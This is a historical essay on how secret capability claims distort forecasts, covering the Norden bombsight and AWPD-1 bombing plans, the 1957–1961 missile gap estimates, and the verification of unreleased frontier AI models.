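# Secret capability claims and how they distort strategic forecasts, from the Norden bombsight to frontier AI

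## How a secret capability becomes a number in a forecast

A capability claim is a statement about what a weapon or AI system can do, made to people who cannot check it. Governments and companies constantly act on such claims because they must decide what to build years before anyone sees the system in real use. Some have been badly wrong. American air planners of the 1930s and 1940s put great faith in the Norden bombsight, a secret device for aiming bombs from high altitude, and around 1960 American politicians fought over a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. Companies still make such claims. In December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but kept the methods secret.

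The bombsight and the missiles were both secret, but it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the errors about them, because a claim passes through several people before anyone plans on it, and any of them can get it wrong.

### From the test range to the budget

In rough outline, engineers test a weapon and someone reports the outcome, usually as a figure or two. Analysts use such reports, and whatever else they have, to estimate what the weapon can do today, then extend that estimate into a projection of a future force or ability. Finally, planners set a budget or a force size based on the projection. By then, the people spending the money may be four steps removed from anyone who watched the test.

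Missile accuracy shows the early steps well. Its usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), which the Department of Defense, in its entry *circular error probable*, defines as the radius of a circle within which half of a missile's projectiles should fall. Suppose ten test warheads land 100, 200, 280, 340, 400, 440, 520, 600, 700 and 900 metres from the aiming point. Five fall within 400 metres and the sixth lands at 440, so the estimated CEP is about 420 metres. But without further assumptions about how misses scatter, ten shots support only the statement, at roughly 98 percent confidence, that the true CEP is between 200 and 700 metres. *Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* notes that more tests give a better approximation.

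That looseness matters because the chance of a hit depends steeply on the CEP. If misses follow the same bell curve in both directions and centre on the target, the chance that one warhead lands within a distance R of it is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). If only a hit within 200 metres will destroy a missile silo, one warhead has a 16 percent chance of destroying it with a CEP of 400 metres and a 50 percent chance with a CEP of 200 metres. A planner who wants to be 90 percent sure of destroying the silo therefore needs fourteen warheads at the larger CEP and four at the smaller. A twofold error in the CEP measured at the test range thus changes the size of the force needed by a factor of more than three.

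The same technical study allows the circle to be centred on either the target or the mean point of impact, which is the middle of the cluster of hits. Warheads that bunch tightly around a point 500 metres from the silo could have a CEP of 100 metres measured from the middle of the bunch, and about 500 measured from the silo. A 1980 article in The New York Review of Books called the distance between the middle of the cluster and the target "bias" and argued that testing could not remove it with any certainty. American crews fired their test missiles westward, from California to Kwajalein lagoon in the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would fire north. Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential science adviser, said in the article that engineers adjust the guidance after each test shot until the missiles land where they should, and that a new route brings a new bias, which nobody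 has managed to calculate beforehand. An Air Force colonel at the Pentagon replied that such factors were unimportant "if we have done our homework right". Readers could not tell which man was right because the test results were among the government's most closely held secrets.

Reports can also mislead people with access to secret information. The Minuteman II missile had an official CEP of 600 yards. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force management official at the time, recalled in a memoir that the general running the programme told a Pentagon meeting in January 1967 that guidance system failures had put about 40 percent of the new missiles out of action. Before taking over the previous summer, the general had been told in briefings that there were no problems. This is one man's recollection, and Fitzgerald wrote as a critic of Pentagon waste. But a CEP covers only the missiles that fly, so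 anyone who knew the accuracy figure but not how many missiles were out of action would have overestimated the weapon.

### Filling the gaps

Analysts seldom have the test reports for a rival's weapons. Their most formal product in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgement on a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the process. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies debate and revise it, and the agency heads consider the result. An agency that disagrees can put its view in a footnote. For much of the Cold War the Office of National Estimates, inside the CIA, managed the work, and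 Kent (1975), who had headed that office, described much the same process.

A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the analysts who drafted an estimate were usually the same ones whose earlier work it drew on, and that estimates included little informed outside opinion.

The 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, now published by the State Department, shows how intelligence agencies filled gaps in their evidence with analogy and assumption. They had counted 25 long-range test firings of the Soviet intercontinental missile, which was good evidence that it worked. But they did not know how many the Soviet Union was making, and had not definitely identified any operational unit away from the test range. To estimate accuracy, they placed "considerable reliance" on the general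 state of the art and on "US analogy", and arrived at a circular error probable of about 2 nautical miles in theory and 3 in operation. For reliability, they assumed, "as working assumptions only", that some 60 to 80 percent of the missiles might be in working order in mid-1960, and that 50 to 60 percent of those on launchers might launch on time and explode near their targets.

Multiplying the two ranges implies that, if every working missile were on a launcher, between 30 and 48 of each 100 would arrive. The agencies' figures for 1963 give 55 to 68. On paper, the force becomes between 40 and 84 percent more effective in three years, without any more missiles and on very little direct evidence.

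The agencies disclosed all of this to their readers, writing that the uncertainty in their CEPs for future years was "very great". The figures become misleading when they are passed on without that caveat. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War NIEs on Soviet strategic forces supplied an agreed set of figures that formed an integral part of American force plans. Some of those figures were partly choices. In the 1960 estimate, the agencies put the Soviet missile's entry into service at 1 January 1960 "for planning purposes". The Navy's intelligence chief thought the evidence insufficient and wanted a date no earlier than mid-1960. His Army counterpart suspected that the missiles could have flown only from research facilities, but he accepted January as prudent. Someone who saw only the date in a table could not tell whether it had been measured or chosen out of prudence.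 According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the gap rested on a comparison between American strength "as then programmed" and erroneous estimates of future Soviet strength.

Guessing what a rival wants can involve the same kind of error as borrowing American engineering figures. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts, warned against mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will do what one's own side would do in its place. His example, in the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, is an apparent South African nuclear test site discovered in 1977. Many American analysts tended to dismiss the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom such a weapon would be useful. Heuer granted that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing better to go on, but he thought nobody should put much confidence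 in the result. The assumption lowered the estimate in this case, and there is no general reason to expect that filling a gap from one's own experience will make a rival look stronger.

### Whose secret it is

A rival may hide its capability, or an organisation may hide its own. These two kinds of secrecy do different damage, though people speak of them as if they were the same.

Davis (2016), drawing on half a century at the CIA, wrote in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts* that adversaries make every effort to deny analysts the facts they most want, through tight security and deception. Before the war of October 1973, the Egyptian government encouraged the belief that it could not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, while it planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles. Both American and Israeli analysts judged war unlikely. Countries can also exaggerate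 their capabilities. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, has argued that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on matching something unachievable. Collecting better data, with more satellites, more informants and more tests by one's own side, helps against both kinds of deception.

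When an organisation hides its own capability, the data exist but critics cannot see them, so letting a qualified critic see the results helps and more satellites do not. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, wrote in *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy* (1997) that secrecy limits review and criticism and lets officials avoid scrutiny of long-accepted beliefs. It quoted a 1970 Defense Science Board task force, which thought that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good" by stifling critical discussion. The commission still saw value in some secrecy, and gave Lockheed's protection of its reconnaissance aircraft programme as a case where it had worked well.

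Secrecy about a real strength can also make forecasts too pessimistic, as it did for several US senators before the 1991 Gulf War. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. The senators, who had access to secret material, voted against authorising the war largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former committee staff member quoted by the Congressional Research Service complained that nobody had given the senators information on American forces or told them, for example, that stealth aircraft would take part.

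Both sorts of concealment often affect the same document. The Soviet Union hid its missiles, so the 1960 estimate had few facts to draw on. The American government then classified the estimate Top Secret, which kept outsiders from questioning the assumptions that had replaced the facts. Secrecy also makes it harder for corrections to get out. Mistakes that were secret "were not open to correction", as the historian Richard Gid Powers put it in a line quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review.

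Publishing a correction may not be enough, either. Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* to the commission's report recalls a survey of a thousand Cubans in the spring of 1960 that found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. The researchers gave it to American agencies. A year later the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs in the hope of a popular revolt, and none came. Moynihan suspected that officials would have taken the survey more seriously had it been classified. He offered this as a guess, but it suggests that secrecy can distort judgment even when good data is available, because people used to secrets may discount whatever is not secret.

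### The same path for AI

Claims about AI systems reach planners in a similar way. A developer runs an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can or will do, and either publishes the score or keeps it private. Forecasters fit a trend to the published scores, and governments and investors base their plans on that trend.

An outsider's ability to check the claim depends mostly on whether and how the developer has released the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. If it is an open-weight model, the developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and anyone with enough computing power can run it and repeat the test. Many frontier models are available only as a service, so outsiders can put questions to them but cannot examine them. An unreleased model is one the developer has trained,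 and may be using internally, but has not made available to the public. The release lag is the time between a developer having a capability internally and the public being able to use it. During that time outsiders depend largely on what the developer chooses to tell them and have no verification, meaning a check that does not depend on trusting the party making the claim.

This arrangement differs somewhat from the Cold War pattern. An American forecaster may find an open-weight model from China easier to examine than an unreleased one from a company in San Francisco. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that software may be harder to verify than traditional military technology. That seems right for unreleased models but wrong for open-weight ones, because outsiders can download and test them, which they could not do with Soviet missiles.

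### Three explanations

There are at least three ways to account for the errors, and they predict different things.

Secrecy may push estimates upward. Owners oversell a capability when critics can't check their claims, and analysts facing a hidden rival choose the prudent figure, as the Army's intelligence chief did in 1960. If so, secret estimates should be too high much more often than too low, and they should overshoot by more than open estimates of similar things do. A count of famous overestimates isn't enough to establish this, because historians are more likely to write about a threat that never appeared than about a secret estimate that proved roughly right.

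Another explanation is that secrecy widens error in both directions. Analysts short of evidence fall back on assumptions, which can overstate or understate a capability. The South African test site and the senators' forecast of 1990 fit this explanation better than the idea that secrecy steadily pushes estimates upward. If it is right, underestimates should be about as common as overestimates, and both should shrink as evidence comes in.

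The remaining explanation is that errors come mainly from unrealistic tests and from institutions with something to gain, and that secrecy only delays the correction. Garwin's complaint about test ranges would hold even if the Air Force published every result, and the general in charge of Minuteman II was cleared to see everything and was still told that all was well. If this explanation is right, people with full access should make much the same mistakes as people without it, and similar mistakes should turn up in programmes that were never secret. More secrecy should only mean that a wrong number takes longer to correct.

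## The Norden bombsight and the American air war plans, 1931–1945

The Norden bombsight is a useful first test of these explanations because historians have both its maker's public claims and the secret documents in which Army planners calculated how many bombers to request. The planners assumed much less accuracy than the advertising promised, but their figures were still too optimistic. The popular story confuses those figures with the advertising. In it, the Army believed the bombsight could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel, planned a war around it, and discovered over Germany that it was not that accurate.

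### Aiming from four miles up

A falling bomb keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed, so the crew must release it well before the target. Correll (2008), in *Daylight Precision Bombing*, gives an example from the historian Stephen McFarland. A B-17 heavy bomber flies at 160 miles an hour, 23,000 feet up. Its bomb takes 38 seconds to fall, while the aircraft covers about 8,900 feet. Air resistance slows the bomb slightly, so the crew must release it 8,875 feet short of the target. At that moment the target lies about 21 degrees ahead of straight down.

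To find that angle, the bombardier entered the altitude and figures from ballistic tables, then looked through a telescope and adjusted the controls until the crosshairs stayed on the target. The settings that held them still gave the aircraft's ground speed and its sideways drift in the wind. The sight, a mechanical computer, used these to calculate the release angle. It steered the aircraft through the autopilot and released the bombs when the line of sight to the target reached that angle.

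This method worked only if the bombardier could see the target and the aircraft flew straight and level on its final run. It also magnified small mistakes. In McFarland's example, errors of two miles an hour in speed and 25 feet in altitude move the point of impact by 115 feet. Nearly all of that comes from the speed error, since two miles an hour is about three feet a second and the bomb falls for 38 seconds.

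### A badly kept secret

Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer living in the United States, designed the bombsight for the Navy. In a 1931 trial at the Navy's proving ground in Virginia, 20 of 42 bombs fell within a band 100 feet deep. The Army Air Corps adopted the sight in 1934. Armed guards patrolled the vaults where the Army stored the sights, and bombardiers swore to protect the secret with their lives (Breanna Lohman, in a chapter of Spencer 2024, *A Wartime Necessity*). Americans knew that the sight existed, but they didn't know how it worked or how well it worked.

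German intelligence knew more, because Herman Lang, who worked in a factory that assembled the sights, passed the drawings to Germany in 1938. German engineers studied the design and thought it inferior to their own Lotfernrohr 7, according to Lohman. The Soviet Union stole a sight in 1940, could not understand it and gave it to the Germans, who soon had plenty more from crashed American bombers, as Correll recounts.

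American officials nevertheless thought the sight gave them a lead. On 2 December 1941, the acting chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics told the Secretary of the Navy that it was the main single advantage American air forces had over those of potential enemies. Secrecy may well have contributed to that mistake. Judging who was ahead required comparing the American and German sights, and an official who believed the drawings were safe had little reason to wonder what the Germans had done with them.

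### The boast and the practice range

Theodore Barth, the president of Norden's company, said in 1940 that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet. That year, as Correll notes, the average Air Corps bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet. The Army's practice figures for 20,000 feet imply that about one bomb in 3,700 would have hit Barth's square. The publicity still continued, and in 1943 the Ringling Brothers circus put on a show for the company's workers in which clowns dropped a prop bomb into a pickle barrel and hit a particular pickle.

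Tests that reporters could watch had been less impressive. In August 1931, before the Army had the Norden sight, Air Corps crews tried to sink an old cargo ship, the *Mount Shasta*, 60 miles out to sea. According to Meilinger (2012), in *Bomber*, they could barely find it, and the one bomb that hit did little damage. Navy gunfire sank the ship, and one headline read "The Bomb Flop".

The Air Corps collected much better data on its practice ranges. Laurence Kuter, an instructor at its Tactical School, compiled the results of more than 200,000 bombs dropped between 1930 and 1938. The bombs missed by about 180 feet on average, and by about 270 feet when dropped from 15,000 feet. But the crews flew in nearly perfect weather without enemy fire, and they dropped most of the bombs from between 4,000 and 11,000 feet. They dropped almost none from above 16,000 feet, although the school's doctrine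 called for attacks from at least 20,000.

It is also unclear whether anyone used the results. Hubert Harmon, who had commanded a leading bomb group, complained in a 1938 Army War College paper that units sent in their scores and heard nothing back. He had the necessary clearance, so secrecy does not explain the lack of response. Meilinger takes the complaint as a sign that Kuter's work may never have improved anyone's bombing.

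### The sum in AWPD-1

In 1941 Kuter and three other officers, Harold George, Kenneth Walker and Haywood Hansell, worked out what an air war against Germany would need. Historians call their plan AWPD-1, after the Air War Plans Division, and the text is available as *Victory Plan (Part B)*. All four had taught at the Tactical School, where the faculty argued that bombers could cripple a modern economy by hitting a few vital plants in daylight. That background made them more likely than other officers to believe the pickle barrel story.

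They chose practice results from June to December 1940, although they knew that errors in earlier years had been considerably smaller. Half the bombs dropped from 20,000 feet fell within 220 feet of the target along the line of flight, and half fell within 275 feet across it. To hit a target 100 feet square, a bomb must land within 50 feet of its centre in both directions. If misses follow a bell curve, the chance of this is about 12.3 percent along the line of flight and 9.7 percent across it. Multiplying the two gives a 1.2 percent chance of a hit.

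If each bomb hits with probability p, the chance that n bombs all miss is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.012, it takes 191 bombs to reach 90 percent. The planners counted one bomb per aircraft and listed 220 aircraft, without showing their working. With 220 aircraft, the chance is about 93 percent. They may have added an allowance for aircraft that never reached the target, since the 1942 plan adds 15 percent for this and 191 plus 15 percent is 220, but this is only a guess. The larger number didn't change how many groups they asked for, because each group sent 36 aircraft on a mission. They rounded 220 down to six groups, and would have rounded 191 up to six.

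Correll's figure of about 220 bombers to destroy a target was only the peacetime requirement. The planners inferred from 15 British attacks on a single target that errors in combat would be 2.25 times those on the practice range. They admitted that they had data for no other case. They then multiplied the force by 2.25 squared, or about five.

The planners squared the 2.25 factor because bombs spread over an area. If every miss becomes 2.25 times as long, the same bombs cover about five times as much ground, and about a fifth as many hit a small target. For a target much smaller than the scatter, the chance p that one bomb hits is roughly 0.22 × A/CEP², where A is the target's area and CEP is the circular error probable. A 90 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 2.3/p bombs, so doubling the error quadruples the number needed. The same square law later made small changes in American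 estimates of Soviet missile accuracy matter a great deal.

The planners therefore raised the number of group missions for each target from six to thirty, or 1,080 aircraft. They had 154 targets and expected each group to fly eight missions a month during six months of good weather. That required 98 groups with 6,860 bombers. The same calculation with unadjusted practice errors gives about 20 groups, so the request for 98 shows that the planners did not believe Barth.

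The planners also assumed that one hit would destroy a target, because each aircraft would release several bombs together and one hit made others likely. Yet elsewhere in AWPD-1 they cited a British estimate that a typical power station, 500 feet by 300, needed about 17 hits. Such a station covers fifteen times the area of the target square used in the calculation, and even with the wartime bombing error, about 37 of 1,080 bombs would land inside the station. The one-hit assumption was therefore safer than it looked, provided that the bombs scattered around the target as the formula required.

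The plan called for more than 63,000 aircraft across all theatres, including training aircraft. By the end of the war the Army Air Forces, as the Air Corps had become, had bought more than 231,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*. Bombing accuracy cannot account for most of that difference, since the total covers every kind of aircraft and the war against Japan. The size of the plan also makes it hard to argue that the planners expected an easy victory.

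### The first combat results

American heavy bombers flew their first raid from England on 17 August 1942. Twelve B-17s attacked a railway yard at Rouen, and nearly half their bombs fell in the general target area. The skies were clear and there was little anti-aircraft fire, conditions that Lohman points out resembled those on the training ranges of west Texas. Ira Eaker, a general who flew on the raid, wrote that his crews could bomb accurately from high altitude "when the weather permits".

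Hansell led the revision of the plan that year. Its section on accuracy, in *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, reports that average errors in the first raids ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. By the square law, a force that misses by 2,890 feet needs 55 times as many bombs as one that misses by 390. The planners settled on 1,000 feet as the long-run average error after "evaluating the effects" of both the obviously wild shots and the hits close to the aiming point. This figure determined the size of the force, but they did not explain how much weight they gave to each group, so nobody can reconstruct the figure from the document.

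They had some reason to think the figure was cautious. The bomb group that flew the raids was poorly trained, and they expected later groups to do better. They also added 15 percent for aircraft that would be shot down or fail to find the target.

The first combat results varied enormously, but the new figure that a team under one of the original planners drew from them was nearly the same as the old one. Hansell later recalled that AWPD-1, the 1941 plan, had assumed an error of about 1,250 feet, according to *The Foundations of US Air Doctrine* (Watts, 1984). But the practice errors in the plan work out to a CEP of about 430 feet, or 970 after multiplying by 2.25.

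### What the bombs did

AWPD-42 assumed that half of all bombs would fall within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* reports that fewer than 15 percent fell that close in October 1942. Correll gives 16 percent for 1943. The Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in England, averaged 31.8 percent from January 1943 to April 1945. If the misses had followed a bell curve, the 1943 result would mean that half the bombs fell within about 2,000 feet, and that crews would have needed four times as many bombs as planned to destroy a small target. The average for the whole period implies a distance of about 1,350 feet and nearly twice as many bombs as planned.

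Those percentages may be too high. The bombardier's account puts more than 60 percent of bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in October 1944, but Lohman reports that 42 percent fell more than a mile from it in the last months of that year. Both figures can hardly describe every bomb dropped. Cloud probably explains much of the discrepancy. In August 1944, crews aimed 94 percent of the tonnage they dropped on Germany by eye, but a few months later only 10 percent. They aimed most of the rest by radar, which put 9.4 percent of bombs within 1,000 feet in poor visibility.

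A web page called *Bombing accuracy* gives 32.4 percent for B-17 groups aiming by eye with less than half cloud cover. This is so close to the Eighth Air Force's well-known average of 31.8 percent that the average may cover mainly good weather. If so, the share for all bombs was nearer a fifth, because crews aimed only about half the tonnage on Germany by eye. A contributor to *B-29 high altitude accuracy*, a forum discussion, says that wartime reports left out missions in which no bomb came near the aiming point. This is an amateur's reading and needs checking against the reports. If it is right, it is an early case of a problem that recurred with the Patriot missile in 1991, when the success rate depended on what counted as an attempt.

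Gross misses are a bigger problem for the planners' formula than a wider scatter would be, because no multiplier on the practice error can account for them. On the curve in AWPD-42, nine bombs in ten land within about 1,820 feet, and only about one in 250 million lands more than a mile away. Real bombs did not follow a single curve, because some crews aimed at the right place and missed by the usual few hundred or few thousand feet, while others aimed at the wrong place. In November 1942 one formation bombed the French port of St Nazaire, 300 miles from its actual target, after mistaking it for somewhere else.

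Crews in the same formation also tended to miss together. The formula treats each aircraft as a separate try, so adding aircraft always raises the chance of success toward certainty. But by July 1943 the standard procedure was for every bombardier in a formation to release when the leader did, so thirty-six aircraft might amount to only one or two attempts at aiming. If the leader picks out the wrong target on one mission in five, a mission's chance of success cannot exceed 80 percent, however many bombers follow. One lead bombardier's scores on five successive missions were 70, 15, 18, 64 and 0.

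Watts criticises the planners for treating war as an engineering problem and leaving out danger, chance and the enemy's reactions. That is a little harsh, since they tried to allow for those things with the factor of 2.25. But they did so only by assuming a wider scatter, and much of the trouble had nothing to do with scatter.

### How much of this was secrecy

Most of the shortfall had ordinary causes. The Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's study of the campaign, called weather the most important influence on a mission's success. Weather cut the potential bombing effort in Europe by 45 percent. In one sample, crews reported smoke or haze on about two missions in five, and it added some 280 feet to the error. Anti-aircraft fire drove formations higher, and each extra thousand feet of altitude added about 60 feet to the error. Of the bombs dropped from between 26,000 and 29,000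 feet, fewer than one in twenty fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Enemy fighters forced the bombers into large formations for protection, which spread their bombs more widely.

The raid on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943 shows how the enemy could disrupt bombing in good weather. Fighters attacked the formations on their way to the target. The first wave scattered its bombs over four miles. Smoke then hid the factories from the crews that followed, and the third wave bombed the city centre.

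The sights themselves were partly to blame. Lohman cites an estimate that mass-produced ones were 5.6 times less accurate than the original specification. They were also so delicate that a scratch on a rotor could ruin one. Lohman attributes the maintenance trouble to this fragility and to hurried production, though the locked vaults and armed guards may also have made repairs harder.

The procurement arrangement, which was only partly about secrecy, limited the supply of bombsights. The Navy held the contract, so the Army had to order its sights through the Navy. In January 1936 the Air Corps bought 206 and received 100, and production did not exceed requirements until June 1944. The shortage was one reason whole formations released their bombs when a single leader did. The Navy had turned to dive bombing but kept sights it was not going to use, out of what Correll calls "service parochialism".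 An open programme with the same two customers could have had the same supply problems.

Secrecy most clearly affected the public, who had no performance figures to check Barth's boasts against. It explains much less of the planners' error. They ignored the advertising and had the practice scores and the first combat results, but still expected bombs to miss by about half as much as they did in 1943. The British also found that they could not hit precise targets, and turned to bombing whole areas at night. This fits the explanation that unrealistic tests cause most of the harm. Institutional interest probably played a part too, since the Air Corps's claim to a mission of its own depended on precision bombing, and advocates of precision bombing wrote the estimates.

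Secrecy may have protected the weakest steps in the calculation. The Army classified AWPD-1 as "Secret", so no outside statistician could ask why one British target should represent every target in Germany, or what would happen if whole formations missed. Later in the war, the Eighth Air Force brought in operations analysts, many of them civilian mathematicians and scientists, and let them study its bombing records. The share of bombs landing within 1,000 feet rose from under 15 percent in October 1942 to over 60 percent two years later, and the bombardier's account attributes some of the improvement to the analysts. The size of their contribution is uncertain because, over the same period, crews gained experience, bombers began to fly lower, and the German fighter force collapsed.

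## The missile gap, 1957–1961

Unlike the planners of the bombing campaign, who had their own crews' bombing scores, American analysts in the 1950s had to estimate Soviet forces from outside a closed country. They misjudged the bombers before they misjudged the missiles. At an air display in Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory worked two shifts, and that a second factory would follow. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate allowed that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that CIA economists under Edward Proctor then noticed gaps in the bombers' tail numbers. The numbers ended in 10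 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, so it was producing only about half as many bombers as projected.

While the CIA and the Air Force were still arguing about this, missiles replaced bombers as the main worry. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October. For the next four years, American politicians and generals warned of a missile gap. In mid-1961, when the danger was supposed to be greatest, the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, has since cited the episode as a caution to people who fear losing an AI race.

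### What the estimates projected

Later accounts disagree about what the analysts predicted. The agencies gave their highest figure in December 1957, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought that two or at most three years later it could have 500. A briefing from the same week, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), dates the 500 missiles to between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official who reviewed the affair in 1968, shortened that range to between mid-1960 and mid-1961 in a paper now in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

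In the body of the estimate, the analysts explained that they had "selected arbitrarily" a force of 500 missiles to see whether the Soviet economy could support it. The number was not a forecast, and they had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build such a force. They assumed that factories would take 10 to 14 months to go from six or seven missiles a month to 40. They also assumed that the factories might have to make more than 700 missiles to put 500 in the field, because the army would need the rest for training, tests and spares. At those rates, making 700 missiles would take just under two years. The analysts put the cost of the missiles and their bases at between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, and judged this well within Soviet means.

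A hurried reader could easily have missed all this. In the conclusions, which the agencies also circulated without the discussion, the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" missile capability as rapidly as possible. A footnote defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Together, the two amounted to a forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles as soon as its industry could make them. The footnote called the definition arbitrary, but only in the discussion did the analysts admit that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build that many so quickly.

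Kaplan argues that when the 500 predicted bombers failed to appear, Air Force Intelligence needed a new threat, so it kept the number and simply changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs". Some officers may have thought this way, but in the written estimates the two forecasts overlapped. In the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (November 1957), the agencies still expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960, so the estimates still included a large bomber force when the large missile force was added.

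In an August 1958 estimate, since published by the State Department, the agencies moved their date for 500 Soviet missiles to 1961, or 1962 at the latest. They added in a footnote that the number did not represent what the Soviet Union was likely to need or to have. They first forecast a probable force in February 1960, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. Now counting missiles on launchers, they projected 140 to 200 for mid-1961, 250 to 350 for mid-1962 and 350 to 450 for mid-1963. Kaplan reports that the Army and Navy dissented with a figure of 50 for mid-1961, but the text of the estimate gives their figure as about 140. The two services lowered it to about 50 only in August 1960, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

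| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could have 500 at some time from mid-1960 to mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | Could have 500 in 1961, or at the latest 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers |
| August 1960 | From about 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100, with dissents from "a few" to at least 120 |
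| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later count | 4 launchers |

The later count rises to 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The February 1960 projection was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, but only four or five times too high for mid-1963. It was closer for 1963 because the Soviet Union eventually built missiles in large numbers. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the Soviet Union went on to build more than American estimates of the 1960s allowed for.

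### Plenty of evidence about tests, little about bases

In February 1961, Sherman Kent, the head of the Office of National Estimates, explained in a draft briefing note for the CIA's director why it was hard to estimate the size of the Soviet missile force. American monitors watched the Soviet test range, and the analysts were confident they had detected nearly every successful launch. From these launches they could work out the missile's range and engines, and estimate its accuracy and reliability within tolerable limits. But Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". For a less important weapon, the analysts would have waited before giving any figures. Since this one was the gravest threat to the United States, they felt they did "not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Stoertz also mentions pressure from American defence planners.

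The same analysts had better evidence on bombers. As the CIA (1961) explained in an annex on method, they based their estimates of current bomber strength mainly on good information about production and military units. For missiles, they relied much more on indirect evidence and on their understanding of Soviet military thinking.

In February 1960, American intelligence analysts forecast the size of the Soviet missile force by working out what a sensible Soviet planner would want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to damage the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. They concluded that with 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviet Union could be very confident of doing severe damage. But American submarines at sea and bombers already in the air could still strike back, so the analysts doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a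 crash programme. They therefore forecast a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent. In a history of the episode reprinted by Bird and Bird, CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter report that the low end of the forecast range matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two.

An attacker needs more missiles when they are less accurate, so with this method, assuming lower accuracy raised the estimate of how many the Soviet Union would build. The analysts acknowledged that Soviet planners would want fewer missiles if they expected better ones than the Americans did.

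In the spring of 1960 an interagency committee reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, thought a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and analysts had seen no sign of work on that scale. But according to Stoertz, they believed missiles could have been deployed even though they had no firm evidence of it.

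American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the lack of evidence did not rule out a large missile force. How much it should have counted depends on how many sites there were to find. With 140 launchers at five to a site, as the analysts had imagined in 1957, there would have been 28 sites. If the photographs covered a tenth of the possible locations and the sites were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 28 would be 0.9^28, or about 5 percent. If there were only one site, with four launchers, the chance of missing it would be 90 percent. Finding nothing would therefore be about 17 times as likely with the small force as with the large one.

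The real evidence was weaker than that, because missiles carried on trains, which the analysts thought possible, would have been harder to spot than fixed sites, and the planes had not yet reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviet Union was building its first operational base. But even if the photographs had been worthless, the agencies should have concluded that the force might be anything from a handful of missiles to a few hundred. Instead they gave a range of 140 to 200, and all of them thought a higher number unlikely. The range reflected only the disagreement among the agencies, which was much smaller than the error they could all have made.

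The estimators were slow to change their minds. A panel of outside missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 long-range tests by the summer of 1959, and learned that there had been 25. The panel decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Stoertz wrote that the estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments". That is reasonable when each year's evidence falls only slightly short of the forecast, but it works badly when the starting figure was arbitrary.

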